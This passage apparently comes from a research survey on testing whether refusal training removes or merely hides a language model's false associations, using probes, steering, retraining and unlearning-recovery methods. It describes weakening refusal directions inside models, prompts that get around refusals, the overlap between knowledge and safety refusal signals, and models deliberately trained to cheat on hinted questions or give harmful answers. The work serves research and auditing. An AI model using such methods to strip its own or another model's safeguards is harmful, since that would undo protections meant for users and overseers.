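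Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, came closer to what an audit needs. They studied numbers that tuned models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. Many of these have no reliable true value, so they trained probes to predict the model's own answers instead. They fed each base model "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation or person, and trained the probes on the resulting activations. They then applied those probes to the tuned version and compared the predictions with the answers it gave when special prompts got around its refusals.

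For many attributes of countries and occupations, the old probes did about as well as new ones trained on the tuned model. They did much worse in other cases, especially for political figures and synthetic names, although the new probes often did badly there too. So tuning can leave refused information in nearly the same form, but doesn't always. Most of the questions were socially sensitive, so the results may not carry over to knowledge refusals.

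When a probe trained on the base model fails on the tuned model, the information may have changed form instead of disappearing. Du and colleagues found that copying activations from a base model into its tuned version nearly always had the expected effect on the tuned model's true-or-false verdicts, but copying in the other direction often failed. They infer that tuning kept the old representations and added new ones. An auditor should therefore also train a new probe on the tuned model before concluding that the information is gone.

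The never-learned control shows how much of the probe's success would occur without the false association. The auditor trains a second probe on the control in the same way and compares how highly each probe ranks New York for Willenborg. His name must stay out of the training data for both probes, or they could learn the false link from the labels. A probe trained on one model may not work on the other if the two models were trained separately, because the same information can take a different form in each. Making both from the same starting model, one with a planted falsehood and one without, reduces this problem.

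### Information the model doesn't use, and information the probe misses

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it to answer the question. The probe may also be detecting a true association. Obama lived in Chicago, so a probe that detects "Chicago" in the activations for his name would succeed even if fine-tuning had completely removed the false belief that he was born there. The auditor can compare the probe's score for Chicago as his birthplace with its score for Chicago as a city where he lived, but even a clear result for birthplace wouldn't show that later layers use the information.

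Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for signs that models use the information the probe decodes by having them compare pairs, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. They turned the choices into rankings, which correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7 for two occupation attributes in Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that models actively use the information. The correlation is suggestive, but the rankings and the probe's predictions could have a common cause elsewhere in the model, and the comparisons also needed a special prompt to get around refusals. Showing that a model uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

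A failed probe can't prove removal either. The information may be in another layer, at another word position, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The probe may also have had too few examples to learn from. Or refusal training may have taught the model to recognise the question and refuse before it recalls any city. The link would then remain in the parameters without appearing in the activations for that prompt, and a differently worded question might still activate it.

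As with multi-step questions, a failure is informative only if the same procedure finds New York in the original model.

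## Switching refusal off inside the model

Steering can show what a model would answer if it stopped refusing, which a probe can't. The auditor finds the internal signal for knowledge refusal, weakens it while the model processes a factual question, and reads the answer. Steering leaves the parameters and the question unchanged, whereas a forced-answer test changes the prompt, which can also change what the model recalls.

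1. Save the activations at the end of the prompt for factual questions the model refuses and for similar ones it answers.
2. Find a direction d that separates the two groups, by subtracting one group's average from the other's or by fitting a probe.
3. Ask a refused question and replace the activations h with h − αd, where α sets the dose.
4. Let the model write its answer, and grade it as right, wrong or refused.
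5. Repeat with random directions of the same length, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can stop a model from refusing.

In the earlier three-response example, lowering the refusal logit from 8 back to 1 would raise the wrong answer's probability from 5% to 87%. Pushing along a direction in a real model usually changes other logits too, so the model may not give the same answer it gave before fine-tuning.

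### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal signal a model uses to distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

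They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. One feature was active on known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown names, such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Both patterns held for all four kinds of name.

These features came from the base version of Gemma 2, but they also affected refusals in the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. Editing the parameters so that no part of the model could produce the unknown-name direction reduced them greatly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors added to strengthen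 the features were large, about twice the length of the activations.

Chat tuning therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

These features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less even to known names, and strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. A model that refuses through this signal may therefore not recall New York at all. An auditor who strengthens the known-name feature would also strengthen recall, and could make the model give a false answer more often than the original model did.

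These labels, like Kang and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity, don't distinguish false associations from ignorance, since a name can count as unknown even when the model strongly associates it with something false. Obama counts as known, so this signal would not lead a model to refuse a question about his birthplace.

### When a familiar name switches refusal off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced each answer. They then tested these influences by changing the features in the real model.

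When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of a sports figure by that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. The chat format itself activated them, so refusing appears to be the model's default in a chat. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

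When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named what they call a "seemingly random" sport, such as chess. The model had probably learned no link between Batkin and any sport, so switching off the refusal produced a guess. An auditor would be wrong to count that guess as a returning hallucination.

The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, although the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model refused instead.

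That refusal is a clear case of suppression. The intervention changed no parameters, so whatever had led the model to give that title for Karpathy was still stored when the model declined to answer. Refusal training does change parameters, so it might remove the hallucination rather than only suppress it.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, whereas Ferrando and colleagues got Gemma to refuse a question about a well-known basketball player this way. The Claude results are also case studies, and the method used gave its developers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

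### A steering test on refused questions

Kazei ran the fullest version of the test, mainly on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. It used a new set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, in three groups:

- 143 well-known facts from before the model's training data ended
- 153 obscure facts from the same period
- 488 facts from after it ended

Without the obscure group, a probe could seem to detect ignorance when it was only detecting recent dates. The group includes questions that the model got wrong even though it probably saw the answers in training, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony (Rod Steiger).

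Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147, all of them recent questions. A probe on the activations before the first word distinguished refusals from wrong answers 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best classifier that used only the question. The gap was larger among recent questions alone, where the probe scored 87.0% and the classifier 77.4%. The activations therefore held information about the coming refusal that the question's date and wording didn't supply.

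The probe's direction was closely tied to the word "as". When Kazei passed the direction through the output head, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including Chinese ones. Most of the model's refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

Kazei then pushed the activations along this direction once, at the end of the prompt, for 30 questions from each outcome. The doses below are fractions of the activations' typical length, and negative doses weaken refusal.

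| Original response | Result | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Still refused | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refused | Became wrong | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right | Still right | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |
| Right | Became wrong | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 33% |
| Wrong | Opened like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
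| Wrong | Became a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |

At the strongest negative dose, 23 of the 30 refusals became wrong answers, 5 stayed refusals and 2 became correct answers. Of the 30 answers that were originally correct, 28 stayed correct.

The 53% at the weaker dose is better evidence that the direction matters than the 77% at the stronger one. At −0.3, three random directions and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels each left 29 or 30 of the 30 refusals in place, while the real direction left only 12. At −1.2, one of the random directions also turned 16 refusals into wrong answers, so some of the 77% may come from the size of the push rather than its direction.

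### The opening words and the knowledge behind them

Kazei concludes that the direction governs how the response opens, not the knowledge behind it. Pushing the activations towards refusal made nearly all the wrong answers open like refusals, but only about 30% of them ended as refusals. The rest opened with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and went on to give an answer. Forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the activations, produced refusals in 37% of cases, about the same as the push.

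Two other directions gave similar results. One came from a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, and the other from an optimiser that searched for the direction most likely to produce a refusal's opening word. All three changed the first word, even though they were 50 to 81 degrees apart. An auditor who finds one refusal direction may therefore not have found them all.

The conclusion is sound, but the experiment's design partly guarantees it. Kazei applied the push after Qwen's last layer, where only the first token is left to compute. The push could not have changed anything the model had already recalled, and the model generated the rest of the response from that token as usual. The result shows how much can depend on the first word, but not whether a push in earlier layers, where the model retrieves facts, would also leave the knowledge intact.

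The refused questions are also poorly suited to finding false associations. They concern events after the training data ended, so the model usually had nothing to recall, true or false, and most of its wrong answers were probably guesses. Two right answers out of 30 is weak evidence that refusal was hiding knowledge. The same test would be more informative with questions about older facts.

The data have some flaws. An automated check of 400 answer keys for recent questions flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise, and 43 as ambiguous. Qwen3-1.7B also graded its own responses, although a stronger model with web search agreed with 87% of its grades. As with R-Tuning, some responses graded as refusals made false claims, such as "As of February 2025, there is no United States Attorney General".

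The effect was much weaker in the other two models. Gemma 2 2B kept at least 26 of its 30 refusals with pushes up to the length of its activations, and with much larger pushes some of its responses began with garbled foreign words. In Llama 3.2 3B, a push about eight times the length of the activations turned only 3 of 15 refusals into wrong answers. If a model still refuses after the push, that is only weak evidence that fine-tuning removed the hallucinations, because the chosen direction may not control refusal well in that model.

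### Measuring how close a model is to answering

A model can be just short of answering or very far from it, and a refusal looks the same in both cases. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure the distance with a margin computed before the model writes anything:

Δ(x) = highest logit of any token that begins an answer − highest logit of any token that begins an abstention

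The model prefers to answer question x if the margin is zero or above, and to abstain if it is negative. In the three-response example, refusal training changed the margin from 5 − 1 = 4 to 5 − 8 = −3, but the wrong answer's lead over the right one stayed at 5 − 3 = 2. An auditor should record both the margin and this lead.

They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. One set contained questions with no definite answer, and the other two contained questions whose supporting text lacked the information needed to answer them. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

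The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about which questions they couldn't answer. But they still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable ones on average, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

Each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks in a layer adds to the final activations, so the margin can be split into their separate contributions. To find the components that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close every gate. They counted a component as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and as promoting an answer if its gate stayed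 open despite the pressure to close.

These components made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Those that promoted an answer tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering. Moderate amplification of the later group cut unsupported answers by about a third, but even extreme amplification didn't eliminate them.

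Switching components off had less predictable effects. Without the abstention-promoting group, the models changed from abstaining to answering about twice as often as the reverse (17.1% against 7.8%). But removing the answer-promoting group also made them answer more (31.7% against 3.4%), because those components also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so an auditor can't assume that a component does only what its label suggests.

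Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That description fits the questions they studied, none of which had an available answer. But the question of where Obama was born does have an answer, so a model that says Chicago has a false association as well as a failure to abstain. Their results explain how a model can answer when it shouldn't, but not which false answer it will give.

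### One refusal signal or several

A model may refuse because it lacks the knowledge, because the request is unsafe, or because the question is ambiguous. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate direction in Qwen3-4B for each reason. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should trigger the refusal. For missing knowledge, one pair asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel.

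They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. Subtracting a direction in some of the middle layers made the model abstain less, whichever of the three reasons it had for abstaining, while random directions had no effect. The computed directions overlapped only slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

Even this small overlap affected the model's behaviour. It had given an uncertain answer when asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. Weakening the direction for harmful requests made it name an actress who doesn't exist. Weakening knowledge refusal may also weaken safety refusal, which is a reason to keep a steered copy away from users.

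In the opposite test, the model had confidently given 1940 as the year of a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. After Itai and colleagues strengthened the direction for ambiguity, it responded with a question about which bill the user meant. However, they checked only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were right, so their abstention rates don't measure how often old errors come back.

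In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overlap. They compared the two kinds of refusal in three models and in copies they had trained further to refuse. The cosine similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. The similarity was slightly lower in each refusal-tuned copy than in the original model.

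The two studies' results may differ partly because Itai and colleagues compared the directions at the layers where steering worked best. The prompts also differed. Son and colleagues used closely matched prompts for the two kinds of refusal, such as requests for the phone numbers of an invented person and a real one, so both of their directions may reflect private information as well as refusal.

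A probe trained on safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal became easier to tell apart in later layers. An auditor should therefore build the direction from knowledge refusals instead of borrowing one from safety research.

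Refusal may also depend on some of the same model components as false answers. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) switched off attention heads one at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They counted a head as supporting hallucination if switching it off reduced the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the right one. They used a similar measure to find the heads that supported safety refusals, and the two groups overlapped noticeably.

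If knowledge refusals share heads with hallucinations in the same way, switching those heads off could suppress both the refusal and the old false answer. It would then look as if refusal training had removed the false association, even if it hadn't. The auditor can check for this by switching off the same heads in a copy of the model saved before refusal training. If that model's false answer disappears too, the test can't detect the association.

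### Which response is the default

Researchers disagree about whether models refuse or answer by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to refuse by default, and a familiar name overrides the refusal. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B instead attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. The model got 156 of the older questions wrong and refused none of them. Its refusals shared several features, including one that was active on every refusal, but no comparable feature marked its wrong answers.

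The missing feature is weak evidence by itself, because Kazei searched only one set of features, which was built from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's activations. The pattern of refusals is more persuasive because it shows directly that not knowing an older fact didn't make this model decline.

Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model refuses or answers by default. Llama 3.2 3B, whose model family went through Meta's factuality stage, refused 97.5% of the recent questions it did not answer correctly, while Qwen refused only about a third of the ones it did not answer correctly. But the two models also differ in pretraining and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

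The Claude study provides better support because it compares two behaviours of one model. Claude completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacked the chat format, but declined to answer in a chat. The parameters were the same both times, so the default depended on the format, and fine-tuning taught the model to behave differently in a chat.

The studies also use different evidence to identify a model's default. Lindsey and colleagues looked at which features the chat format activates, and Kazei looked at which response has a distinctive internal marker. Nguyen and colleagues found that support for answering builds up before support for abstaining. Refusal features could be active in every chat even if support for answering builds up first.

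Whether a model answers or refuses by default affects which signal an auditor needs to change. If it answers by default, weakening the signal that triggers refusal may be enough. If it refuses unless it recognises the subject, the auditor may have to strengthen the recognition signal. That can also strengthen recall, which makes the result harder to compare with the model's original behaviour.

### Matching the answer with the one from before tuning

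A wrong answer that appears when refusal is weakened may be a new guess. Kazei graded the responses only as right, wrong or refused, and had no version of Qwen from before it learned to refuse. The 23 wrong answers therefore show that the model could still hallucinate, but not that any particular hallucination had survived training.

As in the forced-answer test, the auditor has to check whether the wrong answers match the original model's stable ones. Suppose the tuned model refuses 50 questions to which the original model gave a stable wrong answer, and weakening its refusal produces 38 wrong answers, 20 of which match the original model's. If a control model that never learned those wrong answers still gives 6 of them under the same intervention, only the excess of 14 matches is evidence of suppression.

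A mismatch doesn't prove removal either, because the push can change which falsehood the model gives. Qwen normally gave Luis Llosa as the director of the film *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After a push towards refusal, its answer began with "As of 2024", and this different opening was enough to change the name to Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong. The original model therefore needs the same push for comparison. If it keeps only 25 of its 50 wrong answers under the push, 20 matches in the tuned model is a high number.

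A push after the last layer can change the first word, but it can't restore recall that the unknown-name signal has already weakened, so the model might stop refusing but only guess a city. If the old answer doesn't return, the auditor should repeat the test in the middle layers with the same controls, using the smallest push that stops the refusals.

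## Training the model further to see whether the hallucination returns

Probes, steering and forced answers all test the model as refusal training left it. But people often fine-tune a finished model again for a new subject or kind of task, and that can undo its refusals. An auditor can do the same deliberately to a copy of the model. If an old false answer comes back after training that never contained it, the model either still had the false association or is guessing.

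### Two ways to retrain

In the milder test, the auditor fine-tunes the refusal-tuned model on unrelated material, such as several thousand maths problems, and stops at intervals to ask the old questions and count how often the original wrong answers return. This also shows a developer how long the refusals are likely to last in ordinary use.

In the stronger test, the auditor briefly retrains the model on a few of its old false answers, chosen at random, such as "Blaine Willenborg was born in New York", and then asks it about the rest. The training encourages the model to answer such questions again, but doesn't include the false answers to the test questions.

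Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this design to facts that three unlearning methods were supposed to erase from Llama 3 8B. They retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, it recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

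By contrast, recovery of invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing could account for most of that because the questions were multiple-choice. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, an experiment that plants a falsehood by fine-tuning could make removal look easier than it is for a hallucination that arose in pretraining.

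It must also be impossible to infer the test answers from those in the retraining data. Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never been trained on the birthdays. Its best score was 31%, not far above the 25% expected from random choice. Old hallucinations can easily fail this check. If many of the wrong birthplaces are New York, a model retrained on a few of them may start answering New York for everyone. The auditor should pick falsehoods with varied answers and give the control model, which never learned them, the same retraining.

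Deeb and Roger checked that the test can detect hidden information by trying it on a model they knew contained some. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays brought it back to 83% on the others.

A failure to recover the answers is weaker evidence, because if a model suppresses each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts may not bring back the rest. This could well happen with associated hallucinations, since Cheang and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse some of them refused only a third of new ones.

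### Savings

The auditor can also retrain the model on an old false answer itself and count the training steps until the answer returns. That count is informative only in comparison with a control:

savings = 1 − (steps the tuned model needs)/(steps the control needs)

If the tuned model gives the old answer again after 20 steps and the control takes 200, savings are 1 − 20/200 = 0.90. A value of 0 means the tuned model took as many steps as the control, and a negative value means it took more.

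In psychology, "savings" measures how much faster people relearn material they seem to have forgotten. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) traces the measure to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in 1885. Savings can reveal memories that tests of recall and recognition miss. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models that have "forgotten" an earlier language, by counting the training steps they need to reach a set accuracy in it again.

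The auditor has to decide in advance what counts as a return of the hallucination, for example the model answering "New York" in at least half of 20 sampled answers. The tuned model and the control need the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the same refusal training. A control without refusal training might give the false answer sooner, even if the tuned model had kept the association, because further training would have no refusals to undo.

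### Two models trained to misbehave

The most detailed recent evidence on how long suppression lasts concerns misbehaviour rather than factual hallucinations. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first trained two kinds of misbehaving model:

- **A cheating model.** In 80% of its 2,000 training examples, a multiple-choice question came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen it, and the example response followed the hint.
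- **A broadly harmful model.** This one learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, and then gave harmful responses to unrelated prompts, such as suggesting expired medication to a bored user.

They then tried to suppress the behaviour, and judged each method by how far the behaviour fell immediately, how well the reduction lasted through further training, and how much general ability the model kept.

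The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning on good responses. Another was gradient ascent, a common unlearning technique that makes the bad training examples less probable. A third was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

PEARL, the method developed by He and colleagues, extends GRPO. They collected bad responses from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points, and had the model continue both from these partial responses and from the prompt alone. They rewarded continuations that recovered, for example by reaching the right answer after starting to follow a hint. They reasoned that a model whose bad behavior has been partly trained away seldom starts a bad response during ordinary training, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. To separate the effect of the partial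 responses from that of reinforcement learning, they also tried supervised training on corrected versions of those responses.

For the cheating model, the main measure was the exploit rate. Among questions the model gets right without a hint, this is the share where a hint makes it switch to the planted wrong answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 70.3% before suppression. It then changed as follows:

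| | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

The unrelated examples were maths and coding problems with worked solutions and no hints, but training on them roughly doubled the exploit rate for all three methods. Supervised training on corrections did no better than plain fine-tuning after 2,000 cheating examples (35.4%), so PEARL's advantage probably came from combining half-finished responses with reinforcement learning.

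PEARL's effect didn't always last longest. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, exploit rates were about 7.5% with both PEARL and supervised fine-tuning after further training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the exploit rate was lower with supervised fine-tuning. He et al. attribute this to the supervised fine-tuning data, which targeted the hints directly.

The results for Qwen3-4B also show why the criteria should include general ability. Gradient ascent cut the exploit rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. A model in that state wouldn't repeat old hallucinations either, so an auditor should check that it still answers ordinary questions before concluding that the training removed them.

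### Why durable suppression is not removal

GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone trained it to cheat. The models suppressed with the three methods in the table above were well below that, even after the unrelated training. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% therefore means that some of the suppression was lost, but it doesn't show that the planted cheating in particular had come back.

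The broadly harmful model gives a clearer comparison, because He and colleagues also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B on the insecure code. These are the shares of responses that a judging model rated as misaligned:

| Insecure-code examples | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
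| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

(GRPO and PEARL both started with a short round of supervised fine-tuning here.)

The models that had once misbehaved relearned more slowly than the one that never had. The original model reached 13.3% after 2,000 examples, while the fine-tuned one needed about 15,000 by interpolation, so its savings would be 1 − 15,000/2,000 = −6.5. This negative value probably reflects the suppression training, which taught the model to resist misbehaving, rather than how much of the old behaviour it retained. The original model never had that training, so a proper control would be a model that went through the same suppression without first learning from the insecure code.

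The same applies to refusal training. Slow relearning may mean that the model has lost its false association with New York, or only that it has learned to refuse very firmly. A developer might produce the second result with a method like PEARL's, by training the model to stop and admit ignorance after it has begun "Willenborg was born in". This training would probably make the refusals last longer, but the model could learn to stop there without losing the association.

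Unrelated training can also reduce a behaviour. GRPO alone left Qwen3-4B's exploit rate at 74.8%, but the rate fell to 5.2% after the reasoning examples. In the broadly harmful GPT-OSS-20B, the same examples cut misalignment from 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 0.9%. So if an old false answer doesn't return after unrelated training, the auditor has learned little about whether the model still stores it.

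All of this concerns general habits, such as following hints, which many different examples can strengthen or weaken together. A false birthplace is a specific association, and He and colleagues didn't test whether training suppresses or revives such associations in the same way.

### Losing the refusal without recovering the answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied a common kind of further training that weakens refusals. They trained four small models to reason better, using reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems and rewarding only correct answers. They then gave the models problems that lacked necessary information and let them reply "I don't know".

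The training reduced refusal of unanswerable problems by more than 80% in some cases. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing them. With this mixture, the same model refused 85% of the word problems, and its accuracy on a standard maths test was 85% instead of 90%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the exception, refusing only 4% of the word problems until around 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

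The mixture also raised the share of unanswerable factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused from 9% to 99%. But all the answerable test questions were maths problems, so the model may have started refusing factual questions in general.

These results show models losing the habit of refusing, not recovering particular false answers. In one problem, the model had to find the number missing from a run of consecutive integers without being told where the run began. It assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model had no earlier answer to recover, so this was a new error.

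An audit should therefore report both how many refusals disappear and how many old false answers return. Suppose a refusal-tuned model declines 50 questions, each of which it used to answer with the same falsehood every time. After maths training, it and the control each answer 40 of them. If the tuned model repeats 10 of the old falsehoods and the control happens to give 8, the maths training has undone most of the refusals, but there is little sign of the old associations. If the tuned model repeats 28 and the control still gives 8, the excess of 20 is strong evidence that refusal training had only suppressed those associations.

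### What counts as unrelated material

Unlearning researchers have found that the choice of retraining data can determine whether forgotten information returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about 200 invented authors, used several methods to make it forget ten of them, and then tried to bring back those ten authors' names with two kinds of harmless data. One kind contained other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other consisted of questions about the full names of different authors, in the same sentence pattern as the forgotten questions.

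After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on similarly worded questions brought names back within a few steps, while training on facts about the same authors recovered none. For a refusal-tuned model, training on the true birthplaces of other tennis players, in the same question format, may therefore be a more demanding test than training on an essay about Willenborg.

Yoon and colleagues also found flaws in an earlier comparison, which had concluded that training on closely related topics produces the most recovery. The models were trained for one full pass over each dataset, so the larger datasets got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and measured recovery after each one, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In one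 case, meaningless filler text produced about as much recovery as related topics did.

An auditor should fix the number of training steps and test the model throughout. The highest of many measurements tends to be too high by chance, so the auditor must compare it with the highest of the same number of measurements from the control.

### Answers that return very easily

Some supposedly forgotten material, such as the names of the invented authors, comes back after very little training. This may not mean the material was only suppressed, because Zhou found that a model needed only about four steps to learn a typical invented fact it had never seen. With so few steps, it is hard to tell remembering from learning afresh. A lower learning rate would spread the process over more steps and allow a finer comparison.

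Some forgotten answers return without further training. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that unlearning often works by making a model less responsive to important words in the question. Adding a sentence such as "Focus on [these words] to answer" recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. Recovery on the news questions ranged from 10% to 83%, depending on the unlearning method.

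These figures need a control, because the team tried many combinations of words for each question. Even a model that has truly forgotten a fact is more likely to guess it with more attempts. The auditor should give the control the same prompts and the same number of attempts.

Quantization, which rounds the model's parameters, can also bring answers back. The usual explanation, given in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, is that unlearning changes parameters by less than the rounding step. If training moves a parameter from 0.41 to 0.42, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.4 and the change disappears. Light refusal training could be undone in the same way. Rounding adds no information about Willenborg, so if "New York" returned at a rate well above the control's, that would be good evidence that the association was still stored.

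### Methods that resist some of the tests

Several methods from 2026 make unlearned material harder to bring back. Yoon and colleagues rephrased the questions in many ways before the model unlearned them, and later training on similar sentences recovered much less of the material. Varying the wording of refusal examples might make refusals more durable for the same reason. But a model that better resists one kind of retraining may still recover the material under another.

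In an example from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, another recent method called PALU cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on direct questions by 80%, but left it essentially unchanged on questions that required working backwards from a false consequence.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) describes a method that changes only the direction in the activations that a probe uses to detect memorised text. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, this suppressed memorised passages more strongly than training the model to say "I don't know", and preserved more of its general ability. The "I don't know" training, which is the closest of these methods to refusal training, made the model less likely to recite the passages, but a probe could still distinguish them from paraphrases. Some of that signal does not come from memorisation, because an untrained network produced more than half as much of it.

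In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) target stored knowledge directly by changing the layers that contribute most to recalling it. They report nearly complete removal, with general performance falling by 3.1% on one benchmark and 1.7% on another. The removal scores measure what the model outputs before any further training, so they can't by themselves show that further training wouldn't bring the knowledge back.

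### When fast relearning is a false alarm

A model may relearn an old falsehood quickly without having stored it. It may already know the format of the question, the subject's name or the usual kind of answer, and only need to learn the link between them. Zhou designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

The experiment used 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Different copies of the model had different histories with each fact:

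- **Learned:** the model saw the fact itself.
- **Control:** it saw Myrorak with an unrelated code, and zoridium with a different name, but never the two together.
- **Wrong:** it learned that Myrorak's element was something else.

Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones. Finally, Zhou taught every copy the correct fact and measured how quickly each learned it. To measure how long learning took from scratch, Zhou also used a set of facts that no copy had seen.

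The copies that had once learned a fact needed about 0.7 fewer steps than the control copies, a saving equal to 18% of the time it took to learn a new fact. (Zhou divides the saving by the time for new facts, whereas the savings formula above divides it by the control's time.) Learning a wrong answer to the same question gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question alone probably doesn't explain the result.

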